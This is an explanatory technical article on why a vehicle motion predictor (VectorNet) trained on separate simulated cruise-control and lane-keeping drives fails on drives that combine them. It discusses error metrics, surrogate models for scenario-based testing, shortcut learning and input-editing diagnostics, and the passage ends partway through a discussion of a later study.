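# Why vehicle motion predictors trained on separate driving scenarios fail on their combination

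## Predicting where a vehicle will go, and what it means to combine scenarios

A motion predictor is a program that forecasts where a road user will be over the next few seconds. Automated vehicles use them to anticipate the movements of nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and test engineers can use them to forecast what an automated vehicle itself will do. Most current predictors are neural networks that learn from example drives, so their forecasts depend a good deal on which drives they were trained on.

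Suppose a predictor learns from two kinds of drives. In one, a car follows another along a straight road and slows down when the car ahead does. In the other, a car drives alone round a bend and stays in its lane. A person who could do both could probably also follow a car round a bend. Winkelmann, Vasconi and Müller (2023), in *Vectorized Scenario Description and Motion Prediction for Scenario-Based Testing*, trained a predictor on simulated drives of these two kinds and tested it on the combination. It failed, with an average error more than ten times as large as on either kind of drive it had trained on. This simulation study is the only direct evidence for this exact case, though a few later benchmarks test related ones.

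The vehicle under study is the *ego vehicle*, and the one directly ahead of it is the *lead vehicle*. Following a lead vehicle on a straight road is the *adaptive cruise control* (ACC) scenario, named after the driver assistance function that follows a lead vehicle. Driving round a curve with no lead vehicle is the *lane keeping* (LK) scenario. Following a lead vehicle round a curve is the *combined* scenario.

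### What a predictor receives and returns

The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) defines motion prediction as a function from observations of the last few seconds to a road user's states over the next few. The observations usually include the road user's recent positions, those of its neighbours, and a map of the lanes. The output is usually a trajectory, meaning a list of future positions at fixed time steps.

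How far ahead a predictor has to forecast varies a lot. On Argoverse, a public dataset of recorded traffic, *VectorNet* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2020) uses 2 seconds of past motion to predict the next 3, at ten positions a second. On the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, *Enhanced Motion Forecasting with Plug-and-Play Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) uses 1 second to predict the next 8. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, uses 5 seconds to predict the next 11.

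On the road, an automated vehicle has to predict what everyone else will do. In a scripted test, the engineers already know what the lead vehicle will do and need to predict how the vehicle under test, called the ego vehicle, will respond. So Winkelmann and colleagues gave their predictor the lanes, the lead vehicle's whole trajectory and a single starting vector for the ego vehicle (its position, direction and speed), and it predicted the rest of the ego vehicle's path.

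### Two ways to measure the error

The *average displacement error* (ADE) is the mean distance between predicted and true positions over the prediction period. The *final displacement error* (FDE) is the distance at the last time step alone. With $\hat{s}_t$ for the predicted position at step $t$, $s_t$ for the true one and $T$ for the number of steps:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{s}_t - s_t \rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{s}_T - s_T \rVert$$

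For example, a car might enter a left-hand bend while a predictor forecasts that it will go straight and brake towards the end. Positions are in metres, with the forward distance first and the sideways distance second.

| Step | True position | Predicted position | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 0 m |
| 2 | (20, 1) | (20, 0) | 1 m |
| 3 | (30, 4) | (27, 0) | 5 m |

The ADE is (0 + 1 + 5) / 3 = 2 metres and the FDE is 5 metres. The last predicted position is 3 metres short and 4 metres off to the side, and the sideways error alone is more than the width of a typical lane in the simulation (3.5 metres). Neither measure separates the two errors. A predictor that gets the speed wrong can have the same ADE as one that predicts a path off the road, so we have to look at the paths themselves to find out what caused a bad score.

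Assuming that a car keeps its current velocity gives an ADE of 3.53 metres over 3 seconds on the Argoverse test set. Gao and colleagues' model reduced this to 1.81 metres.

### How VectorNet works

The combination experiment also uses that model, VectorNet. Many earlier learned predictors rendered the scene as a coloured image from above and fed it to an image-recognition network. VectorNet works directly on the scene's geometry instead.

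It first represents everything in the scene as short straight arrows, or vectors. A lane becomes a chain of arrows of roughly equal length, and a trajectory becomes a chain with one arrow per time interval, which was 0.1 seconds in the original version. Each arrow is a list of numbers containing the coordinates of its start and end, attributes such as the type of object and the time, and an identifier for the object it belongs to. The origin of the coordinates is the last observed position of the vehicle whose motion it predicts. For the ACC scenario in the simulation, the scene had 74 arrows of seven numbers each, with 48 for the two lanes, 25 for the lead vehicle and one for the ego vehicle.

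The second step merges the arrows of each object into one summary. The same small neural network turns each arrow into a list of numbers. The model then combines the lists from all of an object's arrows by keeping the largest value at each position, which is called max-pooling. It attaches this pooled list to each arrow's own list, so that every arrow carries some information about its lane or trajectory. After three rounds of this, a final max-pooling leaves a single list of numbers, a *feature*, for each lane and each vehicle.

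So far the lanes and vehicles have had no contact with one another. That comes with *attention*. For each pair of objects the model computes a score from their two features, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Each object's new feature is then a weighted sum of information from all the objects. In symbols, with $P$ for the table of all features:

$$\text{softmax}(P_Q P_K^{\top})\,P_V$$

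Here $P_Q$, $P_K$ and $P_V$ are three learned linear transformations of $P$. The first two produce the scores, softmax turns the scores into weights, and the third contains the values that are summed using those weights. The larger an object's weight, the more it contributes to the ego vehicle's new feature.

Finally, another small network converts the ego vehicle's feature into a series of displacements, one per time step, starting from the vehicle's last observed position. Training adjusts all these networks together to make the true paths likely under the model's output.

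When the model computes the displacements, any information it has extracted about the curve and the lead vehicle is in the same list of numbers. Nothing in the design makes the model use the lane only for steering and the lead vehicle only for braking, so it would have to learn that separation from the data.

Ordinary benchmarks may barely penalise a model for ignoring other road users. Gao and colleagues tested VectorNet on the Argoverse validation set with different inputs. With only the vehicle's own past motion, the average displacement error (ADE) was 2.36 metres. Adding the map reduced it to 1.75 metres, and adding the other road users as well reduced it only to 1.72 metres. Other vehicles matter a great deal at some moments, but averaged over that dataset, a model could nearly ignore them and still score almost as well.

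VectorNet dates from 2020. *Fine-Grained Behavior and Lane Constraints Guided Trajectory Prediction Method* (2025) still builds on its way of describing the scene, but current predictors usually return many candidate futures with a probability for each, and some generate the motion of several road users jointly, one step at a time. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting*, put the usual number of candidates at 64, which a later step trims to 5 or 6. The standard scores for such models, minADE and minFDE, count only the candidate closest to the truth, so a predictor that lists the right path alongside several wrong ones can score very well. The VectorNet in the combination experiment made one prediction per drive, so plain ADE applies.

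### Functional, logical and concrete scenarios

The way engineers test automated vehicles largely explains why someone might have separate data for straight roads with traffic and curves without it. For simple driver assistance, manufacturers can demonstrate safety by driving many test kilometres. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, argue that this becomes too expensive at higher levels of automation. Accidents are rare, so most of those kilometres would pass without incident and engineers would learn little from them. Engineers can instead pick situations deliberately and vary them, and Menzel and colleagues define three levels of detail for doing so.

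A *functional scenario* is a description in words, such as "the ego vehicle follows a curved road". A *logical scenario* turns the words into parameters with ranges. For example, the ego vehicle's initial speed lies between 8 and 16 metres per second, and the parameters that define the curve's shape have their own ranges. A *concrete scenario* fixes a value for every parameter, such as an initial speed of 9 metres per second on one specific curve. Only concrete scenarios can run in a simulator or on a test track. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) follows the standard ISO/PAS 21448 in defining a test case as a concrete scenario with criteria for passing and failing.

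Industry uses this scheme. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) mentions a car manufacturer that specified logical scenarios for an automated lane keeping system. Engineers can also use the scheme to classify ordinary driving. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes recording a motorway trip, picking out the concrete scenarios in it and filing each one under a logical scenario whose ranges it fits.

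The drawback is that data from different scenarios can't be pooled, because each scenario has its own parameters. The ACC scenario's parameters describe the lead vehicle: where it starts, how fast it goes, when it brakes, how hard and for how long. The LK scenario instead has four coefficients for the shape of the lane. A regression model built for the ACC parameters can't take the LK coefficients as input, so the search for dangerous cases starts again with each new functional scenario. Winkelmann and colleagues chose VectorNet to avoid this problem. Arrows can describe any road and any set of vehicles in the same format, so drives from different scenarios can go into one training set. They hoped that a model trained on ACC and LK data would also predict the combined scenario, which would spare engineers some of the work of simulating it. Combined scenarios are ordinary driving situations,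 such as a car following a truck round a motorway curve, which Menzel and colleagues use as an example throughout their paper.

### New values and new combinations

A *factor* is one aspect of a scenario that can vary independently, such as the shape of the road or the speed of the lead vehicle. *Compositional generalisation* is correct behaviour on new combinations of factors that were each seen in training.

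Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) give an example from outside driving in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*. They trained a network to draw pictures of two simple shapes from a list of properties (position, size, colour and so on). In every training picture, at least one shape stayed in a fixed base form, such as an orange triangle, while the other could vary. The network reproduced these pictures almost perfectly. It failed when both shapes differed from their base forms at the same time, although each altered shape had appeared in training pictures.

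A compositional test differs from the more familiar problems of *interpolation* and *extrapolation* because every value appeared in training and only the pairing is new. In interpolation and extrapolation, a single factor takes a value that training lacked. Suppose a predictor trains on ego speeds from 8 to 11 and from 13 to 16 metres per second. Testing it at 12 requires interpolation, because 12 lies in the gap between the training ranges, and testing it at 20, which is beyond both ranges, requires extrapolation.

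*LongComp* (Stoler, Francis and Oh, 2025) makes a similar distinction for recorded traffic. It sorts each example by the vehicle's own situation and by that of the surrounding traffic. The "closed-world" test isolates composition because both situations occurred in training, but never together. The "open-world" test does not isolate it, since at least one of the situations never occurred in training.

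The combined scenario is a compositional test in terms of the factors that define it. Winkelmann and colleagues drew the curve shapes and the lead vehicle's speeds from the same ranges in all their scenarios, so the combined drives have no sharper bends and no faster lead vehicles than the training drives. But VectorNet works with coordinates and has no input labelled "curve" or "lead vehicle speed". In the ACC data the lead vehicle is always more or less straight ahead. On a curve it moves off to the side, into positions where no lead vehicle appeared in training. A new combination of familiar factors can therefore be much like extrapolation in the coordinates the model processes.

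With two factors, and only two settings for each, the scenarios fit in a small table:

| | No lead vehicle | Lead vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| **Straight road** | Baseline (none of the three scenarios) | ACC |
| **Curved road** | LK | Combined |

Together, the ACC and LK data include straight and curved roads, and drives with and without a lead vehicle. They cover both rows and both columns but leave the bottom right cell empty.

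*One-factor-at-a-time data* is training data in which each example differs from a baseline in only one factor. Here the baseline is an empty straight road, and ACC changes the traffic while LK changes the road. The experiment did not include separate baseline drives, but the ranges for the curve coefficients include zero, so some of the LK roads will have been close to straight.

Collecting data this way is appealing because it requires far fewer kinds of drives. Four factors with five settings each give 625 combinations, but the baseline and all the combinations that differ from it in one factor number only 17. The other 608 change two or more factors at once, and collecting more drives of the same 17 kinds does not add any of them.

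## The experiment: cruise control, lane keeping and both at once

Simulating an automated vehicle in detail is slow. Each run in *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) took between tens of seconds and several minutes. If a scenario has ten parameters, testing every combination of five values for each takes nearly ten million runs, or more than eighteen years of computing at one minute per run.

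Engineers therefore run a sample of the tests, fit a fast statistical model to the outcomes, and use it to predict the outcomes of the rest. The model is called a *surrogate model*, or metamodel. It usually takes the parameters of one scenario and returns a single safety figure, such as the smallest distance between two vehicles. According to *High-Dimensional Fault Tolerance Testing of Highly Automated Vehicles Based on Low-Rank Models* (2024), surrogate models perform poorly in previously untested scenarios.

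Winkelmann and colleagues wanted to use VectorNet as a surrogate that could transfer from one scenario to another. They presented the work at the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium in June 2023.

Giving the model the lead vehicle's whole trajectory reverses the usual prediction task. This makes the task easier in that the model does not have to predict whether the lead vehicle will brake. However, the model gets only the ego vehicle's starting state and must infer the rest of that vehicle's motion from the lane and the lead vehicle. This is harder than on Argoverse, where a predictor can do fairly well by extending the vehicle's own recent motion.

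### The simulated drives

The drives came from a small data generator. It describes each lane by a third-degree polynomial, which gives the sideways position $y$ of the lane at a forward distance $x$:

$$y = c_0 + c_1 x + c_2 x^2 + c_3 x^3$$

The coefficient $c_0$ shifts the lane sideways, $c_1$ sets its angle at the start, and $c_2$ bends it. The coefficient $c_3$ lets the bend tighten, ease off or turn the other way. If $c_2$ is 0.004 and the other three are zero, the lane has moved 10 metres to the side after 50 metres. On a straight road, both $c_2$ and $c_3$ are zero.

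A lane-keeping controller steers the ego vehicle along its lane. When there is a lead vehicle, a *proportional controller* also adjusts the ego vehicle's speed to hold a gap of 2 seconds, which is 24 metres at 12 metres per second (43 km/h) and 16 metres at 8 metres per second. The correction is proportional to the error, so a car that is 4 metres too close gets twice the correction of one that is 2 metres too close.

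For each drive, the generator picks values from fixed ranges for the scenario's inputs, such as the lane's coefficients or when and how hard the lead vehicle brakes. It also adds some random variation. Each drive lasts 5 seconds, divided into 25 steps of 0.2 seconds.

In the combined drives, the ego vehicle uses the same two controllers as in the separate ones, steering by the lane and setting its speed by the gap. A model that had learned these two rules separately would need no other rule to predict the combined scenario.

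### Training on the parts and testing on the whole

Winkelmann and colleagues trained VectorNet on ten different mixes of drives and tested it on 10,000 drives from each scenario. The mixes that bear most directly on the question use a single scenario, or ACC and LK together:

| Training drives | Test drives | ADE |
|---|---|---|
| ACC | ACC | about 0.4 to 0.5 m |
| LK | LK | about 0.4 to 0.5 m |
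| Combined | Combined | 0.52 m |
| ACC and LK | ACC or LK | below 0.5 m |
| ACC and LK | Combined | **4.69 m** |

The model trained on separate adaptive cruise control and lane keeping drives predicts both kinds of drive well. On drives that combine the two, its error is nine times that of the model trained on combined drives.

Training on combined drives brought the error down to 0.52 metres (third row), about the level of the simpler scenarios. The error would not have fallen this far if the main problem were that combined drives are harder to predict in general, that the vector format leaves out something that matters on a curve with traffic, or that VectorNet is too small to represent steering and following at once. The network and the test drives were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the training drives. Winkelmann and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and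 say that a model needs enough variance in its training data to generalise comprehensively.

An ADE of 4.69 metres is an average over 25 steps, so it doesn't show how the error builds up, but two simple cases give an idea of its size. If the predictor gets the path right but the speed wrong by a constant amount, the error grows steadily and the last position is about 9 metres off, which corresponds to a speed error of about 1.8 metres per second. If it gets the speed right but predicts a straight path where the road bends, the error grows with the square of time and reaches about 13 metres at the end. For a car travelling at 12 metres per second, the prediction would be that far off if it ignored a bend with a radius of 135 metres, an ordinary curve on a country road.

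By the same arithmetic, an ADE of 0.52 metres corresponds to a constant speed error of about 0.2 metres per second, which a test engineer could probably accept. Either version of the 4.69-metre error would make the forecast useless for judging whether two cars come close to each other.

### Comparison with two regression models

Test engineers usually want to know how close the vehicles came, how hard the ego vehicle braked or how far it strayed from its lane, and they rarely need the whole path. Winkelmann and colleagues therefore computed minimum distance, deceleration and lateral position from VectorNet's predicted paths, and compared the errors with those of two regression models that predict these values directly.

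One of them, *extra-trees*, is a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts drives by yes-or-no questions about the inputs, such as whether the lead vehicle brakes for longer than a second, and the model averages the trees' predictions. The other is a *Bayesian neural network*, which returns a spread of likely values instead of a single number.

*Probabilistic Metamodels for an Efficient Characterization of Complex Driving Scenarios* (Winkelmann, Kohlhoff and colleagues, 2021) had already benchmarked both the Bayesian network and extra-trees on simulated emergency braking, car following, lane keeping and parking. The Bayesian network gave the true outcomes the highest likelihood in three of those four scenarios, but it took about half an hour to train on 10,000 tests, while extra-trees took about half a second. Extra-trees are built from decision trees, which are poor at capturing interactions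 between inputs and so explain an outcome mainly by one input at a time.

VectorNet had lower errors than the regression models in only part of the comparison. That is a respectable result, because a single VectorNet model handles all three scenarios, while each regression model handles only one.

VectorNet is also at a disadvantage in this comparison. The regression models train directly on the safety figure, while VectorNet trains on positions, and a small error in position can become a large one in the figure. This is clearest for deceleration, which can be calculated from three successive positions. At steps of 0.2 seconds, an error of 5 centimetres in the middle position changes the result by 2.5 metres per second squared, which is as much as fairly firm braking. Minimum distance depends entirely on the moment when the vehicles are closest, so a path that is accurate for most of the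 drive can still give the wrong value.

The comparison provides little evidence about unseen combinations, because the regression model for the combined scenario was trained on combined drives. It was never tested on a combination missing from its training data, which is the test VectorNet failed. The comparison does support a more modest use of VectorNet, in which engineers pool data from several scenarios and predict further drives of the same kinds.

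### What a wrong prediction does to the choice of tests

A surrogate model that is wrong about the combined scenario would lead engineers to choose poor tests. They normally choose tests in a loop. In *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025), the engineers define a scenario by parameters such as the speeds of the ego vehicle and an obstacle. They run a few tests in a detailed simulator and fit a surrogate to the outcomes. They then use the surrogate's estimates in a formula called an *acquisition function* to choose the next test, and update the surrogate with that test's outcome.

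The 2021 benchmark used an acquisition function that looks for the boundary between safe and unsafe drives. If $P$ is the probability, according to the surrogate, that a test will turn out critical, the function is

$$a = 1 - 2\,\lvert P - 0.5\rvert$$

The value of $a$ is 1 when the surrogate predicts a 50% chance of a critical outcome and falls to 0 when the predicted chance is 0% or 100%. The loop then draws new tests in proportion to $a$. A region where the predicted chance is 1% has $a = 0.02$, so it receives one fiftieth as many tests as an equally large region where it is 50%.

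This works well when the surrogate is roughly right. Three of the four models Winkelmann and colleagues tried could find 90% of the critical tests while making critical tests at least a hundred times more frequent among those selected. The last 10% were much harder to find, and for some scenarios the models did no better than an even spread of tests. In the lane-keeping scenario, the controller occasionally became unstable, and the Bayesian network treated these rare events as noise. Winkelmann and colleagues warn that a poor surrogate can lead engineers to miss critical events or get a biased estimate of the risk.

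Wrongly predicting a safe drive is much worse than wrongly predicting a collision. If the surrogate predicts a collision that doesn't happen, the engineers run the test and lose only a few minutes of computing. The result also goes into the training data, which improves the surrogate. If it confidently predicts a safe drive where there would have been a collision, nobody runs the test, so the error isn't corrected.

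A surrogate that fails on combined drives could easily make the costly mistake. Suppose the lead vehicle brakes on a left-hand bend and the ego vehicle comes within 2 metres of it. A predictor that sends the ego vehicle straight on might place it 10 metres to the right of the lead vehicle by that time. The predicted minimum distance would then look comfortable, and engineers who were searching for near-collisions would skip the test. (If they were searching for lane departures, the same prediction would raise a false alarm on nearly every bend.)

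An error margin based on separate ACC and LK drives would not catch this. In one of the methods that Sorokin and colleagues tested, the surrogate predicts a safety figure and the program adds a margin on either side, based on the surrogate's average error on validation data. If the whole interval lies on one side of the safety limit, the program accepts the prediction and skips the simulation. Validation data from ACC and LK drives would give a margin suited to those drives, but the average position error in the combined scenario was about ten times as large.

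Even without new combinations, this way of skipping tests had a hidden cost in their study. They compared it with simulating every test in detail, under the same time limit, and grouped the failures into types by how the vehicles moved. The figures are averages over six runs for the number of failures, and the share of all known failure types for the coverage:

| Scenario | Failures, all tests simulated | Failures, with surrogate | Types covered, all tests simulated | Types covered, with surrogate |
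|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking for a pedestrian | 76 | 164 | 60% | 11% |
| Another car cutting in | 129 | 88 | 83% | 17% |
| Motorway lane change | 16 | 37 | 77% | 55% |

In two of the three scenarios, the surrogate helped find more than twice as many failures, but of fewer types, so the failure count alone would have made the search look more successful than it was. These surrogates had trained on detailed simulations of the scenario they were predicting, which made their task much easier than VectorNet's in the combined scenario.

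Sorokin and colleagues' own method predicts only whether a fast, simple simulator and a slow, detailed one would agree on the outcome, rather than how the vehicle would behave. It uses the fast simulator where the two would probably agree. The method covered 94%, 100% and 88% of the failure types in the three scenarios. When they reran a sample of the tests that had passed in the fast simulator, 20% of the emergency-braking tests and 16% of the lane-change tests failed in the detailed one, so the method still missed some failures.

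Another safeguard is to use the surrogate only for a first ranking. *TerrainForge* (2026) describes a system that alters the shape of the road in recorded scenes. Its surrogate ranks the possible alterations, and a full simulation with several vehicles then determines the final result for the selected ones. The simulation eliminates all false alarms, but it doesn't test alterations that the surrogate ranked too low.

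Engineers therefore can't use a model trained on ACC and LK drives to decide how many combined drives to simulate. They would have to simulate some combined drives anyway to check its predictions, which is the work they had hoped to avoid.

### How far the result reaches

The experiment is small, and its limits affect some results more than others. Winkelmann and colleagues report no repeated training runs. A neural network starts from random values, so two runs on the same drives give slightly different models, and without repeats we can't tell how much of a difference between two errors is due to chance. The 2021 benchmark repeated every configuration 50 times and reported the spread. Testing on 10,000 drives gives a precise score for one trained model but doesn't show how another training run would have scored.

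Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.52 and 4.69 metres, but it could explain the difference between 0.4 and 0.5 metres, or any similarly small difference between training mixes. The exact size of the large error is also uncertain, because a network's behaviour outside its training data can vary a lot from run to run. A second run might have given 3 metres or 7.

The training sets were also small. Gao and colleagues trained the original VectorNet on 211,000 recorded sequences from Argoverse, and separately on 2.2 million trajectories from an in-house dataset. More ACC and LK drives would still have contained no lead vehicle on a curve. They might have changed the network's predictions for that case, but the experiment doesn't test this.

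VectorNet was also the only network in the test of unseen combinations. Another design might have failed less badly, or in a different way.

The simulated drivers are much simpler than real ones. In one respect this strengthens the result, since the correct behaviour in the combined scenario is just two simple rules applied together, and the model still failed to predict it. It also makes the result harder to apply to real traffic. People slow down for bends and leave a different gap when they can't see far ahead, so how they follow another car depends partly on the road. Recorded drives on straight roads with traffic and on empty bends might not contain enough information to determine how a real driver follows another car around a bend. A predictor could then fail on the combination even if it had learned everything it could from its training data.

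Searches by title and topic found no replication or direct follow-up of the experiment, although a later paper that cites the study could contain one under another name. The closest later work is the LongComp benchmark by Stoler and colleagues, which also withholds combinations of familiar situations from training. It uses recorded traffic and different predictors, so it can't confirm the figure of 4.69 metres.

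## How separate training data teach the wrong rule

Winkelmann and colleagues attribute the failure on combined drives to "insufficient variance" in the training data. The curves, the starting speeds and the lead vehicle's braking varied a good deal, but the pairing of road and traffic did not. The ego vehicle always drove straight when there was a lead vehicle and always kept a constant speed when the road curved.

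### Two rules that fit the same drives

At least two rules describe these drives equally well:

- The *separate rule*: the lanes set the path, and the lead vehicle, if there is one, sets the speed.
- The *switching rule*: if there is a lead vehicle, drive straight and follow it. Otherwise, follow the lane at constant speed.

| Drive | Separate rule | Switching rule |
|---|---|---|
| ACC | Straight path, speed matched to the lead vehicle | Straight path, speed matched to the lead vehicle |
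| LK | Curved path, constant speed | Curved path, constant speed |
| Combined | Curved path, speed matched to the lead vehicle | **Straight path**, speed matched to the lead vehicle |

The switching rule is a *shortcut*, a rule that fits the training data through a correlation that doesn't hold in general. It gives the same predictions as the separate rule on every ACC drive and every LK drive, so the two rules have the same training error, and more drives of these two kinds wouldn't change that. Validation doesn't help either, because the tenth of the drives that Winkelmann and colleagues set aside for it came from the same scenarios as the rest.

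The separate rule seems obvious to us because we know that roads bend whether or not there is traffic on them. The network learns only from the training drives, where a lead vehicle always appears with a straight path. Which rule it learns depends on factors unrelated to which is correct, such as its random starting values and which pattern is easier to learn. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) calls this kind of failure *shortcut bias* and analyses it in models simple enough for exact mathematics.

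The opposite mistake also fits the data. A model could predict that the vehicle follows the lane at constant speed whenever the lane curves, and use the lead vehicle in its prediction only on straight roads. On a combined drive, it would predict the right path but the wrong speed.

### How large the errors get

Some round numbers show what each mistake costs. They are an illustration and don't come from the experiment.

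Suppose a car travels at 12 metres per second on a lane that leaves its initial heading as $y = 0.002x^2$, which is a bend with a radius of about 250 metres. After 5 seconds the car is 60 metres further on, and the lane has moved sideways by

$$0.002 \times 60^2 = 7.2 \text{ metres}$$

A straight-line prediction is therefore about 7 metres off after 5 seconds, or two lane widths. Its average error over the 5 seconds is 2.4 metres.

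Now suppose the predictor gets the bend right but keeps the speed constant while the car actually slows down by 2 metres per second squared. At the end, the predicted position is too far ahead by

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 5^2 = 25 \text{ metres}$$

The average error is about 8.3 metres. Both errors grow with the square of time, so each average is a third of the final error. Missing a moderate slowdown can therefore cause a larger error than missing a gentle bend, and an ADE of 4.69 metres could come from either mistake or a mixture of the two.

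When VectorNet was trained only on ACC drives, its ADE on combined drives was 8.96 metres. That model had never seen a bend, so this is roughly the error to expect from ignoring bends altogether. The model trained on ACC and LK drives had about half that error, so it probably didn't apply the switching rule strictly. It may have bent its paths too little, or followed the lane on some drives and not on others.

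The LK drives contained no lead vehicles, so the 2.40-metre ADE on ACC drives of the model trained only on LK drives is roughly the error from ignoring the lead vehicle in this simulation. That is well below the 8.3 metres in the illustration, partly because the simulated lead vehicles brake for only 1 to 3 seconds and often start braking late. Ignoring the lead vehicle would therefore account for only about half of the 4.69 metres, and much of the rest is probably error in the path. This argument is loose because each figure comes from a single training run.

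### When two cues carry the same information

VectorNet failed in a different way after training only on combined drives. It did well on ACC drives, with an ADE of 0.43 metres, because an ACC drive is a combined drive on a road without a bend. On LK drives, its ADE was 14.86 metres, the worst result in the experiment. For comparison, predicting that a car travelling at 12 metres per second never moves gives an ADE of about 31 metres.

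This is surprising at first, since the model had trained on 2,000 drives with the same kind of curves. It even did worse than the model trained only on ACC drives, which had an ADE of 12.47 metres on LK drives although its training data contained no curves.

Winkelmann and colleagues' explanation is that the model had learned to predict the path from the lead vehicle and made little use of the lanes. Both vehicles drive along the same lane, and the ego vehicle is roughly where the lead vehicle was 2 seconds earlier. A model could therefore get both the path and the speed nearly right without using the lanes, by copying the lead vehicle's track with a delay. It could not do this on an LK drive, which has no lead vehicle.

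The lanes and the lead vehicle's track are *redundant cues*. Either is enough to predict the path, so training doesn't force the model to learn both. The ACC and LK data had a different problem: the presence of a lead vehicle was correlated with the shape of the road. In the combined data, the generator set the road shape and the lead vehicle's speed independently. A lead vehicle was as likely on a left-hand bend as on a right-hand one, and it braked on both, but its track always followed the road.

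Adding ACC drives doesn't remove this redundancy, because they also have a lead vehicle whose track shows the path, so the model can predict the path without using the lanes. A model trained on 2,000 combined drives and 2,000 ACC drives still had an ADE of 9.18 metres on LK drives, more than twenty times that of a model trained on LK drives. It isn't clear why adding the ACC drives helped as much as it did. A model trained on only 200 combined drives had an ADE of 9.95 metres on LK drives, so either training on ten times as many combined drives made this failure worse or chance differences between training runs are large.

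Part of the error may also have a simpler explanation. None of these models had processed a scene without a lead vehicle. Its absence changes the weights that the attention step gives to everything else, which could disturb the prediction even in a model that made some use of the lanes.

### The same problem in imitation learning

Researchers had met this problem earlier in *imitation learning*, which trains a model to copy an expert's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model trained on camera images that include the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light. On the road it drives badly, because the light comes on only after someone has braked. A model trained with the dashboard hidden has to predict braking from the pedestrian in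 front of the car instead, and it drives well. The extra information makes the first model worse, which de Haan and colleagues consider a telltale symptom of "causal misidentification."

Models can perform a task worse when their input includes the previous action. This happened in simple control tasks and video games. In Pong, models that could see the previous action predicted the expert's moves better on held-out examples but played worse. In driving tests in the video game GTA V, a model that received the car's past positions predicted human driving better than one that didn't, but it averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other model. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the tendency to repeat the previous action the copycat problem.

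The lead vehicle's track has a similar role in the combined data. The road determines both vehicles' paths, so the lead vehicle's path predicts the ego vehicle's path very well, even though the ego vehicle doesn't steer by it. However, an imitating model acts on its own predictions, and its mistakes take it into situations the expert never encountered. VectorNet only makes a forecast, so its mistakes don't build up in this way. The unfamiliar situation comes entirely from the choice of test scenario.

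De Haan and colleagues point out that it is generally impossible to tell from recorded data which inputs cause an action. Someone has to intervene, for example by switching the brake light on and off and watching whether the driver reacts. They train one network to act on any chosen subset of the inputs, then find the right subset by asking the expert about situations where the candidate subsets lead to different actions, or by testing the candidates directly. With a simulated driver, researchers can intervene by simply deleting the lead vehicle and running the drive again.

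### Editing the input to find out what a model uses

Winkelmann and colleagues inferred their explanation from example predictions, in which they could see where the predicted paths went. A few examples can't show how often a model makes a particular mistake, or which part of the scene is responsible. Editing the input can. We take a combined drive, change one thing, and compare the model's new prediction with its old one:

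| Edit to a combined drive | If the model uses the separate rule | If the model uses the switching rule |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the lead vehicle | The path stays the same and the speed becomes constant | The path changes from straight to curved and the speed becomes constant |
| Straighten the road, and the lead vehicle's track with it | The path becomes straight | Almost nothing changes |

This test would be fairly easy to interpret for the model trained on ACC and LK drives, because the edited scenes would be familiar to it. Removing the lead vehicle from a combined drive leaves an LK drive, and straightening the road leaves an ACC drive. If removing the lead vehicle changes the predicted path from straight to curved, an unfamiliar scene can't be the reason. Engineers could also make the edits gradually, for instance by moving the lead vehicle farther ahead, to see when the prediction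 changes.

Testing the model trained only on combined drives requires a different edit, because a scene without a lead vehicle is unlike its training data. Engineers could straighten the lanes but leave the lead vehicle's track curved, so that it leaves the road. A model that uses the lanes would predict a straight path, and one that copies the lead vehicle would predict a path off the road. This scene is also unlike the training data, but it contains both cues, so the prediction would show which has more influence when they conflict.

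Winkelmann and colleagues report no edits of this kind, so their explanation remains plausible but untested.

### What such edits have shown in other predictors

Several groups have edited the inputs of larger models trained on recorded traffic. None of them tested car following on curves, but they found the same kinds of dependence.

In *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021) added a turn, a double turn or a ripple to the road just ahead of the car in scenes from Argoverse. They slowed the car down where it would otherwise have been too fast for the bend. For each scene, they searched for the version in which the predicted path went furthest off the road.

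| Predictor | Scenes with an off-road prediction, original road | Scenes with an off-road prediction, altered road |
|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 1% | 66% |
| WIMP | 1% | 63% |
| DATF | 2% | 82% |
| Rule-based lane follower | 0% | 0% |

The search for the worst version makes these rates much higher than they would be on typical bends. But the lane follower's perfect score shows that the altered roads were drivable and the map contained enough information to stay on them. Bahari and colleagues suspect that the predictors had learned to extend the car's past motion. In most recorded scenes, the last 2 seconds already show where the car is going, so past motion and the map are redundant. VectorNet could not have learned this shortcut in the combination experiment, because it was given no past motion.

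*CausalVAD* (2026) describes a related dependence in a driving planner. Vehicles in straight lanes usually drive straight, and in one case study the planner predicted a straight path despite signs of sideways movement, risking a collision.

A predictor can also use other road users as a substitute for the map. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had people mark every road user that influenced the automated vehicle's driving in scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Five people labelled each scene, and a road user counted as causal if any of them marked it. On average, only 13% of road users were causal. Roelofs and colleagues then deleted all the others. Since the deleted road users had not influenced the vehicle's driving, its true path stays the same, and a good prediction should barely change.

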